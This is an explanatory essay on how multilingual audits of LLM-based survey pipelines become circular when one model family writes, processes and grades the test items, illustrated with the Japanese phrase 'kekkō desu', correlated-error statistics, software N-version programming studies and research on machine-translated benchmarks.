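# Circularity in multilingual audits built, processed and graded by one model family

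## What a multilingual audit tests, and where one model family can enter it

An elicitation pipeline is a system that collects people's statements about what they want or value and turns them into categories, summaries or scores. Organisations now build these systems on large language models, which can process open-ended answers in many languages. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used such a pipeline for interviews in 70 languages. A multilingual audit checks whether a pipeline preserves meaning, so that a refusal in Tamil still counts as a refusal in the final figures.

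These audits also often depend on language models. A model may write or translate the test items, and a model may decide whether the pipeline handled them correctly. This can cause problems when one developer's models do both and also run the pipeline. A phrase that those models misunderstand may never appear in the test. The pipeline may misclassify it when a real person uses it, and the grading model may mark the result correct, in which case the audit passes a faulty pipeline.

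### From an answer to a statistic

Suppose a government asks people in twenty countries whether an AI system should make the final decision on applications for housing benefit. The pipeline translates each answer into English or, in some designs, works on the original text. It assigns each answer to a category such as "accepts", "refuses" or "undecided". It summarises people's reasons, perhaps with a few quotations, and counts the answers in each category to produce a figure for each country.

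An official who sees "71% accept" for Japan cannot see the sentences behind that figure. Any misreading in translation or classification affects the total, and misreadings in the same direction do not cancel out. If the pipeline counts polite refusals as consent, a country where people refuse politely will show a higher acceptance rate than one where they refuse bluntly, even when opinion in both is the same.

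To look for such errors, an auditor needs an audit set, which is a set of test items whose meaning the auditor knows or can check. The auditor runs the items through the pipeline and records how often the output matches that meaning in each language. *Clio* (2024) reports a test of this type. Clio is Anthropic's tool for grouping users' conversations with Claude by topic, and it closely resembles an elicitation pipeline. Its developers tested it on artificial conversations whose topics they knew in advance, and it recovered the right topic for 95.4% of the English conversations and 92.7% of the Georgian ones, the lowest figure among fifteen languages. Topic is fairly easy to get right, however, because a reply about housing benefit has the same topic whether the speaker accepts or refuses.

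### Builder, processor and grader

An audit has three roles. The builder makes the test items and usually the answer key. The processor is the pipeline under test. The grader decides whether the processor's output is right.

People can build and grade an audit, and some grading needs no judgement. If the pipeline returns a category and the key lists the correct one, a line of code can compare them. Summaries and translations are harder to grade because many different wordings can be right, so teams often use a model judge. A model judge is a language model that receives the material, the pipeline's output and grading instructions (a rubric), and returns a score, a label or a preference. Researchers usually call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge".

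A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a base model, training data or training methods. OpenAI's GPT models form one family and the Claude models another. If a team uses a large Claude model to grade a small one, both models are from the same family.

A low-resource language, such as Yorùbá, has little digital text and few labelled datasets, and models are usually weaker in it. Japanese has plenty of text and labelled data, so the example that follows does not depend on a shortage of data.

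### One reply, followed through an audit

The Japanese phrase *kekkō desu* can accept an offer or decline it. Shoji Kudaka, in a language column for Stripes Japan, translates it as a gentle "no, thank you" but warns that in some contexts it means "that's good". The ambiguity matters in door-to-door selling. Hiroshima Prefecture's *契約の理解とルール*, a consumer guide to contracts, lists the phrase among vague replies that can be taken as yes or no, and advises people to say "I don't need it" instead.

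A respondent in the housing survey might complain about machines that cannot hear a person out, then answer "kekkō desu" when the interviewer asks whether an AI should make the decision. A Japanese reader who had followed the conversation would take this as a refusal.

Before the survey began, the team had a model write Japanese test items in which people refuse. The model produced sentences such as "No, I do not want an AI to decide", all grammatical and with an explicit negative. It never produced *kekkō desu*. The pipeline classified every item correctly, so the audit reported a perfect score on Japanese refusals.

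The pipeline translates the phrase in the real answer as "That's fine" and files the reply under "accepts". As a further check, the team has a model judge review a sample of real answers that includes this one. The judge belongs to the same model family as the pipeline, translates the phrase the same way and marks the label correct. The audit file now counts the woman's refusal as acceptance and lists it as a successful classification.

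This example illustrates a mechanism, not a measured failure of any current model. A current model may well handle this phrase because it turns up in language columns and consumer leaflets. Expressions that nobody has written up are likelier to cause trouble.

In *Ebisu*, Peng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured something close to it in Japanese finance. They collected 94 exchanges in which companies answered investors' questions. Two experts with native-level Japanese labelled each answer on a five-step scale from strong commitment to strong refusal, and 22 models then attempted the same task. The best model matched the experts on 61% of the answers. Models trained mainly on English also gave higher average commitment scores than Japanese-adapted models of the same size, which Peng and colleagues attribute to a tendency to mistake indirect refusals for agreement. But in one of the two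 pairs they cite, both models labelled fewer than 7% of the answers correctly, so the gap between their averages is weak evidence for that explanation. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

The "known meaning" of such a reply can be hard to establish. In *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a 253-item version of the same test to four leading models under five rubrics. When the rubric stressed practical meaning over literal wording, 27.5% of the answers that experts had labelled as weak commitments moved to "neutral". In one typical exchange, a company promises to "consider positively" a higher dividend. This is a weak commitment under a literal rubric, which matches the experts' label, but a polite way of promising nothing under a pragmatic one. The rubrics differed in length and in their examples, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect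 of politeness. It does show that a grader consists of both a model and its instructions. A processor and a grader that use the same rubric could therefore share a misreading even if different companies made their models.

### Four ways for the roles to overlap

One family can hold any two of the three roles, or all of them, and the consequences differ.

In the multilingual test of Clio, Claude wrote the conversations and a Claude-based pipeline sorted them, so one model family was both builder and processor. The 92.7% for Georgian therefore measures how well Claude sorts Georgian written by Claude. Georgian speakers may phrase things in ways the set does not include. An independent grader would not fix this, because a grader can assess only the items in the set. A Georgian speaker could notice what is missing, but only if asked to review the test as well as the answers.

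If native speakers write the items, *kekkō desu* has a fair chance of being in the test, but the grading becomes the weak point. If one family both processes and grades the items, the pipeline can misread the phrase and still pass. Benchmarks do use this arrangement. *M-GATE* (2026) has models translate English text into another language and back, and three model judges then compare the two English versions. The judges come from companies whose models are also tested. *M-GATE* checked the panel against human ratings and looked for family preference, which is extra credit a grader gives its own family's outputs beyond what their quality earns. Relative to the other two judges, a judge scored models from its own maker 0.025 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5, far less than the differences between models.

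That comparison checks the judges against one another, so it cannot detect a mistake that all three make. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) uses human labels instead. It measures how much more a judge prefers a related model than human labelers do, then subtracts the same excess for six unrelated judges. The result was still positive for most pairs of judge and related model.

A judge with no family preference could still approve "accepts" for *kekkō desu* in the housing survey if it interpreted the phrase as the pipeline did. This would be a shared error, in which two stages make the same mistake on the same item, so neither exposes the other's error. Family preference affects how much credit an answer receives, not how its meaning is interpreted, so a low figure for family preference does not rule out shared errors.

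When one model family both builds and grades an audit, the audit can penalize a pipeline for a correct answer. Suppose a model writes *kekkō desu* into the audit set as an example of acceptance and records "accepts" in the key, but the preceding conversation makes it a refusal. A pipeline from another developer correctly classifies the reply as a refusal. The grader, from the builder's family, marks this wrong, but would give full marks to a pipeline that made the builder's mistake. If the team trusts the audit, it may adjust its pipeline until the pipeline makes the same mistake.

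When one model family builds, processes and grades an audit, no stage adds outside knowledge of the language. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) studies this arrangement by separating the advantage a model gains by writing the test from the advantage it gains by grading it.

### Circular and merely inaccurate graders

An audit is circular when its verdict depends on the same abilities it is supposed to test. Circularity differs from ordinary inaccuracy, so the more accurate of two graders can be the more circular one.

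Suppose a pipeline misreads ten of 100 Japanese replies, and a poor grader judges one reply in five wrongly, with mistakes that are independent of the pipeline's. The grader will flag about eight of the ten misreadings and about 18 of the 90 replies that the pipeline handled correctly. The resulting score of 74% understates the pipeline's true accuracy of 90%, but someone who knows Japanese can still find most of the pipeline's errors by checking the 26 flagged replies.

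A second grader misjudges only ten replies, half as many as the first. Those ten are the ones the pipeline misread, and the grader misreads them in the same way, so it flags nothing and reports 100%.

Real graders fall somewhere between these two, depending on how often the stages fail together. Circularity does not prove that a pipeline is bad. A sound pipeline would also have scored 100% with the second grader, so the score cannot distinguish a sound pipeline from a bad one.

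### Why teams accept the overlap

Human grading is slow and expensive because, for every language, a team has to recruit and train qualified speakers, collect several judgements on each item and settle disagreements. A model judge can grade, as *BabelJudge* (2026) puts it, "at a fraction of the annotation cost", and it can start the same day in every language surveyed.

Habit also seems to play a part. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual work or for low-resource languages. Fifteen relied on a single judge family, and 26 used GPT models as judges. Relying on one judge family becomes circular when that family also wrote the items or runs the pipeline, which can easily happen by default when most teams use the same few models.

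Few models handle low-resource languages at all, so a team that wants a separate model family for each role may not find three that are good enough. Expert speakers who could check the work are also scarce, which is part of the reason teams are tempted to use a model as the judge. The review found no paper that covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language, and the only sub-Saharan African languages in its sample were Maasai, Swahili and Yorùbá.

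## How an error can pass all three stages unseen

A grader misses more of a pipeline's errors when the two err on the same items more often. A short formula gives the size of that overlap.

### The probability that two models err together

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a simpler arrangement than an audit. They gave two models the same list of claims and recorded, for each false claim, whether each model accepted it as true. They call it false agreement when both do. Its probability is

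p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ is the share of false claims that the first model accepts, and p₂ is the share that the second accepts. ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated, positive when they tend to fall on the same claims, and negative when they tend to fall on different ones. The product p₁p₂ is the overlap expected by chance, and the remaining term is the effect of correlation. Each square root is the standard deviation of one model's errors, counting an error as 1 and a correct verdict as 0. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds for any two readers, human or machine.

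In an audit, the processor corresponds to the first model and the grader to the second. For each test item, we choose one tempting misreading, such as labeling the *kekkō desu* reply "accepts". The processor errs if it assigns that label, and the grader errs if it would approve it. The audit misses the error when both happen.

The study doesn't match an audit pipeline exactly. Each model in the study judged the claims independently, whereas a grader usually sees the processor's output, and Gorbett and colleagues caution that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's work. Pipelines also tend to have more than two labels, so an error passes only if the grader would approve the processor's particular wrong label. If the processor files a refusal under "accepts" and the grader takes it for "undecided", both are wrong, but the grader still flags the label.

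### An audit of 1,000 items

Suppose an audit set has 1,000 items and the processor gets 100 of them wrong, so p₁ is 0.1. The grader is prone to the same misreading on 20% of items, so p₂ is 0.2. The two square roots are 0.3 and 0.4, so the probability of a joint error is 0.02 + 0.12ρ.

With ρ = 0, the grader misses 20 of the 100 errors and flags the other 80. The audit reports an error rate of 8%, which is somewhat below the true rate of 10% but still useful. With ρ = 0.5, the grader misses 80 errors and flags 20, so the audit reports 2%. Neither model is less accurate in the second case, but more of their errors fall on the same items.

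| Correlation (ρ) | Errors missed | Errors flagged | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 8% |
| 0.25 | 50 | 50 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 2% |
| 0.67 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The 0.5 is illustrative and somewhat higher than the averages of 0.36 and 0.42 that Gorbett and colleagues measured within model families using two methods.

The last row of the table is a mathematical limit. Two models cannot err together more often than the more accurate one errs at all, and if their error rates add up to more than 100%, some overlap is unavoidable. These limits are the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

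max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ probability of a joint error ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

In this audit the bounds allow anything from 0 to 100 missed errors, so knowing each model's accuracy gives the auditor almost no information about how many errors got through. The lower bound becomes informative when a grader is very lenient. A grader that would approve 95% of misreadings must miss at least 50 of the 100 errors, whatever the correlation.

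Gorbett and colleagues also calculate the share of errors that disagreement exposes:

1 − (probability of a joint error) / min(p₁, p₂)

This is the share of the more accurate model's errors on which the two models disagree. In the example, the processor is more accurate, so this is also the share of pipeline errors that the audit finds. That share is 80% with ρ = 0 and 20% with ρ = 0.5. If the grader were more accurate, the auditor would have to divide by p₁ instead, because the processor's errors are the ones that matter. In the study, disagreement exposed about 40% of the better reader's errors on average.

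A grader can be poor even if its errors correlate little with the pipeline's. Suppose the team switches to a grader whose errors are unrelated to the pipeline's but which is so weak in the language that it would approve 90% of misreadings. It would miss 90 of the 100 errors, ten more than the better grader missed with ρ = 0.5.

The example ignores false alarms by assuming that the grader approves every correct label. A real grader that misreads a reply will often reject the correct label for it. With ρ = 0.5, the grader is prone to the misreading on 120 items that the processor got right. If it rejected all of those labels, the audit would flag 140 items and report an error rate of 14%, which is above the true rate. But 120 of the 140 flags would be mistaken, and a speaker of the language who checked them would find only the same 20 real errors. The example also assumes that every label is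 plainly right or wrong and that the 1,000 items represent what respondents say.

### Hard items that never enter the test

That last assumption fails if the builder avoids expressions that its family misreads. Suppose the builder leaves out 60 of the 100 items that the processor would get wrong, much as the model in the housing survey never wrote *kekkō desu*. The processor then gets 40 of the remaining 940 items wrong. If the grader still misses four errors in five, it flags only 8, so the audit's reported error rate is about 0.9%, while the processor's error rate on real answers is still 10%.

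Better grading could fix only part of this, because even a perfect grader that found all 40 remaining errors would report 4.3%, less than half the true rate.

The 0.9% figure holds if the missing items are a representative mix of errors the grader would have caught and errors it would have missed. When one model family both builds and grades, the builder might instead leave out mainly the errors that the grader would miss. If all 60 were of that kind, the grader would flag 20 of the remaining 40 errors, and the audit would report 2.1%. The grader would then appear to catch half of all errors, although its ability in the language had not improved.

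### What agreement leaves open

Suppose the pipeline labelled a reply "accepts" and the grader approved the label. The speaker may have accepted, making both models right, or refused, making both wrong. The audit entry is the same in either case, and collecting a thousand such entries does not help, because each has the same two explanations. Gorbett and colleagues prove more generally that, without ground-truth labels, nobody can determine how often two models consistently make the same mistake, because swapping the true and false claims leaves every recorded verdict unchanged.

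The problem also affects judges that give scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, treat each score as the true quality of a response plus the judge's error. Raising the true quality and lowering every judge's error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged. If three judges give a summary 4.4, 4.5 and 4.6 out of 5, the summary may deserve 4.5, or it may deserve 2.5 and all three judges overrate it by about two points. The judges differ by the same amount in both cases, so their disagreement cannot reveal the shared error. Afrin and Shihab conclude that an auditor needs either outside evidence about quality, which human reference labels can supply, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

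Some statistical methods estimate error rates from patterns of agreement, but they rely on an assumption about how readers' errors are related. The best known, the Dawid–Skene method, usually assumes that among items with the same true answer, one reader's errors are unrelated to another's. Gorbett and colleagues used it to estimate an upper limit on false agreement. For claims about film reviews, the measured rate exceeded that limit in 51 of 78 pairs of models. The method had counted some shared mistakes as evidence that the models were right.

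Agreement is informative when errors are unrelated. In the 1,000-item audit with ρ = 0, the grader approves 920 labels, 20 of them wrong, so approval reduces the chance of an error from 10% to about 2%. With ρ = 0.5, it approves 980 labels, 80 of them wrong, so the chance of an error is still about 8%. Someone who saw only the approvals could not tell which audit they had.

### Finding contradictions without an answer key

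A few shared errors can be found without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its complement, so that exactly one of the two is true, and ask each model about the two claims separately. In one pair, the claims are that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, a minimum for the rate of false agreement.

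The consistency floor is only a minimum because a model can also accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. In their example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so false agreement is 10% and the consistency floor is 6%. In the other four, at least one model flipped, and the verdicts alone do not show that the two share an error. If the models agreed on the true claim in the remaining 90 pairs, the verdicts would be compatible with any rate of false agreement from 6% to 100%.

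An auditor could try this on the reply from the housing survey. The two claims would be "In this conversation, the speaker agrees that an AI should decide" and "In this conversation, the speaker does not agree that an AI should decide". The auditor would show each claim, with the whole conversation, to the pipeline's model and to the grader. If both models accepted both claims, the auditor would have found a shared error without knowing any Japanese.

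But a model that takes *kekkō desu* to mean "that's fine" would probably not contradict itself. It would accept the claim that the speaker agrees and reject the opposite claim. Two models with this misreading would both flip, and the reply would add nothing to the floor. The method catches models that are confused or too ready to say yes, but not models with a settled misunderstanding of a phrase, which is more worrying in a multilingual audit. It also cannot find anything in replies that the builder left out.

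The claims in each pair must also be worded so that exactly one is true. Gorbett and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails otherwise. "Accepts" and "refuses" would be a poor pair, because a respondent might want an AI to decide simple cases and a person to decide the rest. Two models could reasonably accept both descriptions, and the auditor would count a shared error where there was none. A model that writes the claims in the respondent's language may also get the negation wrong.

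Their measurements show that the floor depends heavily on how the models answer. They tested 15 models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on complementary claims built from four datasets, mostly of English text. When they took the models' yes-or-no answers at face value, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from models saying yes too easily, and correcting for that tendency lowered the range to 30% to 78%. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, using both claims of each pair, which encourages consistent verdicts. On one dataset, the floor then accounted for only 5% of false agreement, and in 73% of cases both readers had flipped.

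A high floor is therefore a good reason to distrust a pair of models, but a pair with a low floor can still agree on much that is false. On the three harder datasets, after the correction for yes-saying, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair agreed on was false, while the floor was only 2% to 11%.

### The precedent in software reliability

Engineers met this problem decades ago in critical software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. This should make the software much more reliable if the versions fail independently. Some engineers also proposed it as an easy way to test software, by running two versions on many inputs and assuming that the output is right whenever they agree. A model grader that approves whatever matches its own reading relies on much the same assumption.

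*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

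Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, while independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Programmers who worked separately still made the same mistakes. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one version of the program and 37 in another, and the first version failed whenever the second did. The shared faults that the researchers examined occurred at both universities.

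Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not hold for other programs. They said N-version programming might be less reliable than predicted in theory, but could still be useful. Proponents of the method still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

A theoretical explanation already existed. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, start from the observation that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. For any one input, two separately written versions fail independently, so the probability that both fail is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, in the notation that Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*,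 use for the same result, this becomes

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the two versions fail together more often than they would if they failed independently, even when their authors never had any contact.

The same reasoning applies to two models reading survey answers. Imagine 1,000 replies, of which 100 contain an idiom that each model has an 80% chance of misreading. Both models read the other 900 correctly. Each model then misreads about 80 replies, an error rate of 8%. Both misread about 64 of the same replies, because all their errors fall among the 100 with the idiom. If their errors were unrelated across the whole set, they would share only about six. This overlap can occur whenever the same replies are hard for both models, even if they have different developers and no shared training data. Belonging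 to the same model family could increase it.

Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation number could describe joint failures, since their probability varies from one input to the next. The same doubt applies to ρ in the 1,000-item audit. An average over a whole audit set, most of it plain sentences, could be low even if the models failed together on nearly every indirect refusal. Auditors would do better to estimate ρ separately for the kinds of expression they worry about.

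The theory gives a more hopeful result when the versions come from different methods. Popov and Littlewood explain that a covariance then replaces the variance, and it measures whether the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. The covariance can be negative if each method does well where the other does badly, and joint failures are then rarer than they would be if the versions failed independently. A second grader is therefore most useful if it has trouble with different replies than the first.

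Popov and Littlewood also consider a team that uses disagreement between two versions to find faults and then fixes them. In the worst case, whenever both versions fail, they give the same wrong output. Fixing every mismatch then improves the individual versions but leaves the combined system's failures unchanged. Similarly, in the 1,000-item audit with ρ = 0.5, a team that corrected all 20 flagged errors and reran the audit would see a perfect score while 80 errors remained in the pipeline.

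Two experiments from 2026 suggest that language models repeat the pattern when they write programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents built on models from several developers. They obtained 48 working programs and ran them on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most failures came from two of the specification's fifteen conditions, where many programs computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in three programming languages and in programs written by agents from different vendors. Redundancy still reduced failures, since groups of three programs that voted failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single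 program.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of problems (224) with twelve models, mostly small or already dated. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, rising to 72% on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Majority votes among five programs achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

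Shared errors are easier to study in code than in survey answers, because a test can establish what a program should have returned. These experiments do not show how often two models misread the same Japanese reply, but they make it unsafe to assume that separate models will fail on different inputs, especially for the unusual inputs that an audit most needs to cover.

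## Test items translated by a model, and the usual checks on them

Many teams get their test items by translating English ones, so an error can enter an audit before the pipeline has processed anything. Someone writes an item in English, such as a reply that refuses an AI decision, and records the correct label. A model translates the item into each language of the survey. An automatic check then compares the translation with the English or scores its quality. If the translation passes, the team adds it to the audit set with the label recorded for the English item.

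The label describes the English sentence. It is right for the translation only if speakers of the other language would understand the translation the same way English speakers understand the original. A team can complete all these steps without consulting anyone who speaks that language.

### What translation removes from an item

Even an accurate translation can make a poor test item, because it may lose the difficulty that the audit was meant to test. Winogrande tests common sense by asking a model which of two things a sentence refers to. In one item, people worry that wine will ruin the bed and the blanket, but one of the two survives. English grammar allows either answer, but in Ukrainian the verb must agree with its subject, and the words for "bed" and "blanket" have different genders. Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, point out that an existing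 Ukrainian version uses a neuter verb, which fits only "bed", the correct answer, so a model could get the item right from grammar alone. Their version lists all the possible verb endings so that the grammar no longer reveals the answer.

Translated survey replies could lose their ambiguity in a similar way. A model asked to put "No, thank you" into Japanese might write *iie, kekkō desu*. This is natural Japanese, but *iie* means "no", so the item no longer tests whether the pipeline understands *kekkō desu* on its own. The same can happen with an English idiom such as "I wouldn't say no", which accepts an offer. A translator that understands the idiom may write the equivalent of "Yes, I'd like that", which almost any pipeline would classify correctly, while a word-for-word translation might produce a sentence that nobody says.

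Other features are missing because the English source never had them. Japanese speakers choose between levels of politeness that English does not mark, so a translated reply gets the translator's default level, and the audit may contain no very deferential refusals. An English item also gives a translator no reason to write in dialect, or in the mixture of Hindi and English that many people in India use. Studies of translated tests mostly count mistakes, so they can miss this omission when the translation is correct standard Hindi.

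Some translation tools also damage items in cruder ways. In *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024) used Meta's translation model NLLB to translate test sets into 198 languages. NLLB tended to skip sentences in paragraphs and to add invented content to short phrases such as names and dates. They advise translating one sentence at a time. But Yukhymenko and colleagues trace many errors in existing tests to translators that handled questions and answers separately, without the context that links them. Translating sentence by sentence would be a bad choice for a reply like *kekkō desu*, whose meaning is clear only from the preceding conversation.

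### Errors that lower a score and errors that raise it

A translation error's effect on the score depends on whether the pipeline makes the same mistake. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples from tests translated into European languages. In a French item, "wrong" in the moral sense became *faux*, which means "false". In a Danish one, a shorter stopping distance became a shorter stopping time. A Slovenian maths problem had metres instead of feet, which made the expected answer wrong. In each case, a model solved the English item and failed the translated one. It may have understood the translation but been marked wrong because the answer key still followed the English.

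A model from the same family as the translator might instead connect *faux* with "wrong", as the translator did, and match the answer key. The audit would count the answer as correct, although a French speaker would have understood the question differently.

In a hypothetical audit set of 1,000 translated replies, 100 mean the opposite of the English to speakers of the target language. The pipelines below all classify the other 900 correctly, but they differ in how many of the 100 mistranslated replies they classify by the English meaning instead of the meaning speakers would understand.

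| Mistranslated replies read as the translator intended | Accuracy according to speakers | Audit score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% |
| 50 | 95% | 95% |
| 100 | 90% | 100% |

The audit ranks the pipelines in the wrong order, so a team that relied on it would choose the pipeline that misinterprets 100 replies over the one that interprets every reply correctly.

The middle row is also misleading. Its score of 95% is correct only because two kinds of error cancel out. The pipeline understood all 50 replies that the audit lists as failures, and the 50 replies it misunderstood are listed as successes.

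### How well models find translation errors

A team could remove mistranslated items if it had a reliable way to find them, but researchers have done little to test the available methods. *Déjà Vu* (2025) lists meta-evaluation, the testing of evaluation methods, among the things most lacking in the evaluation of multilingual models.

Thellmann and colleagues ran such a test on EU20, a collection of five English benchmarks that the translation service DeepL translated into 20 European languages. They selected 25 items in each of nine languages, 225 in all. One professional per language marked the wrong words and classified each error. Four language models and xCOMET-XXL, a neural network that scores translations, then marked errors in the same items. A model's mark counted as a match if its overlap with a professional's mark covered at least 80% of the shorter mark.

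OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came closest to the experts, finding 44% of the passages they had marked. Its F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms and would be 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55, ranging from 0.34 to 0.78 across languages. xCOMET-XXL scored 0.28, and the other three language models scored between 0.13 and 0.23.

These figures probably somewhat understate the models' performance, because a model can detect an error but mark slightly different words. In a further test on translations with deliberate errors, Mistral-Large's F1 for errors of meaning rose from 0.34 to 0.60 when the researchers accepted marks extending up to three words or word fragments beyond the error on either side. Each language had only one expert, so it is also unclear how closely two experts would have agreed. Newer models may do better, but in spot checks GPT-5.2 missed subtle differences in meaning, which an audit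 of survey replies needs to catch.

Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026), in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, applied automatic checks to all of EU20. xCOMET-XXL, which scores translations from 0 to 1, gave median scores of 0.97 to 0.98 for ARC, a set of short science questions, and 0.42 to 0.65 for HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible ending for a description of an everyday scene. Three language models also checked the translations for errors, and a translation counted as clean if at least two of them found none. This was true of 73% of the ARC translations and 19% of the HellaSwag translations. Both methods gave HellaSwag the lower scores, so they are useful for deciding where human reviewers should start, and the study recommends using them this way.

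The percentage of clean translations is less trustworthy. The three voters, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama 4 model and Mistral-Large, had each found only 8% to 17% of the marked passages in the comparison with experts, and an error that two of them miss does not stop a translation from counting as clean. By their vote, 57% to 73% of translations were clean for ARC and two other tests. On a sample from the same three tests, GPT-5.2 found at least one error in about 63% of cases, which would leave about 37% clean. The samples differ, but a gap this large suggests that the result depends heavily on which models do the marking.

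Thellmann and colleagues also estimated how much translation errors affect test results. For 651 combinations of item and language, they recorded whether eight models answered correctly in English and in translation. Accuracy was 6 to 8 percentage points lower when a translation contained at least one marked error, after adjusting for the language, the test, the model, faults in the English original and whether the model had solved the item in English. Among items that a model had solved in English, the difference was 6 to 11 points. Based on GPT-5.2's marks, translation errors would account for an overall loss of about 4 points.

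The result is a correlation, as the study acknowledges, and some sentences may be hard both to translate and to answer. It also leaves out most of the errors that matter for circularity. Language models marked the translation errors for this analysis, so any mistranslation they missed stayed in the error-free group. If the tested models shared the mistake, it would not have lowered their scores either. The estimate therefore mainly measures unfair penalties and cannot show how much shared errors raise scores.

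Correcting for the marked errors raised the eight models' scores by 1 to 4.6 points but hardly changed their ranking. This is reassuring for tests whose translator is unrelated to the models. DeepL had translated the items, so no model was tested on its own family's translations, and the reversed ranking in the table above was unlikely to occur.

### Translations that models choose and approve

Better translation would leave fewer errors to find. Yukhymenko and colleagues translated four widely used tests into eight languages, including Ukrainian, Lithuanian and Turkish, using methods in which a model improves on its own first attempts. In one method, T-RANK, a judge model ranks several translations of the same item over several rounds. The order of the candidates changes each round because models tend to favour certain positions. The judge then reviews all the candidates again and corrects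 the winner. Changing the order did not fully remove the position bias. In a run with five candidates, the one in second position still received the best average rank.

Yukhymenko and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that their translations are better, some more dependent on models than others. The largest figures come from a model judge. GPT-4o-mini translated MMLU, a set of exam questions, and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash compared the result with Global-MMLU, an earlier version produced by Google Translate and partly corrected by people. In Ukrainian, Gemini preferred the new translation for 8,750 questions and the old one for 2,016, with 3,276 draws. In Lithuanian, the margin was smaller, 7,382 to 3,478.

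The judge, Gemini, was deliberately chosen from a different family than GPT-4o-mini. This protects the comparison from a judge's bias toward output from its own family, but not from errors that the two models share. The result also depends on what kind of writing Gemini scores highly, and some model graders give higher scores to text that reads like a translation.

Yukhymenko and colleagues also treat higher test scores as evidence of better translation. On average, four mid-sized models scored 3.4 percentage points higher on the new versions of Winogrande than on existing ones, and 0.9 points higher on MMLU. Removing translation errors could raise scores, but scores could also rise because the translation removed what made an item difficult, or because the translator and the tested models make the same mistakes. In the item about the wine, the faulty translation should produce the higher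 score, since its grammar reveals the answer. On the Ukrainian Winogrande, one model scored 3.9 points lower on the new version, while the other three scored 2.3 to 5.5 points higher. A better translation could explain a change in either direction, so the scores alone cannot establish which version is better.

The more independent evidence shows a more modest improvement. FLORES and WMT24++ are collections of texts with human reference translations. Yukhymenko and colleagues translated these texts from English into Ukrainian with GPT-4o-mini and used an automatic metric to compare the results with the references. T-RANK raised the score from 0.827 to 0.845 on WMT24++ and from 0.937 to 0.940 on FLORES. Asking a model to check and correct a single translation lowered the score slightly on WMT24++ and did not change it on FLORES.

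People wrote or edited the reference translations, so a mistranslation can lose points even if every model would accept it. This makes the comparison stronger evidence than Gemini's verdicts. But the metric is itself a neural network, and the texts are mostly short and do not come from the tests the team translated. The results show that the method can improve translation in general, but not that a particular test item kept its meaning.

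Professional translators had already produced Bulgarian versions of the four tests. All four models scored higher on the professional version of Winogrande, and three did on MMLU. On HellaSwag and ARC, all four scored higher on the automatic version. Yukhymenko and colleagues conclude that some languages and tests still need human translators for the best quality. The professional translations are independent of the models, but this comparison also relies on test scores, so it is just as unclear what a higher score means. Bulgarian speakers could have compared the two versions more directly by reading them side by side.

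### Back-translation

In back-translation, a person or a machine translates the item back into English, and the team compares the result with the original. This lets a team check a translation into a language none of its members can read.

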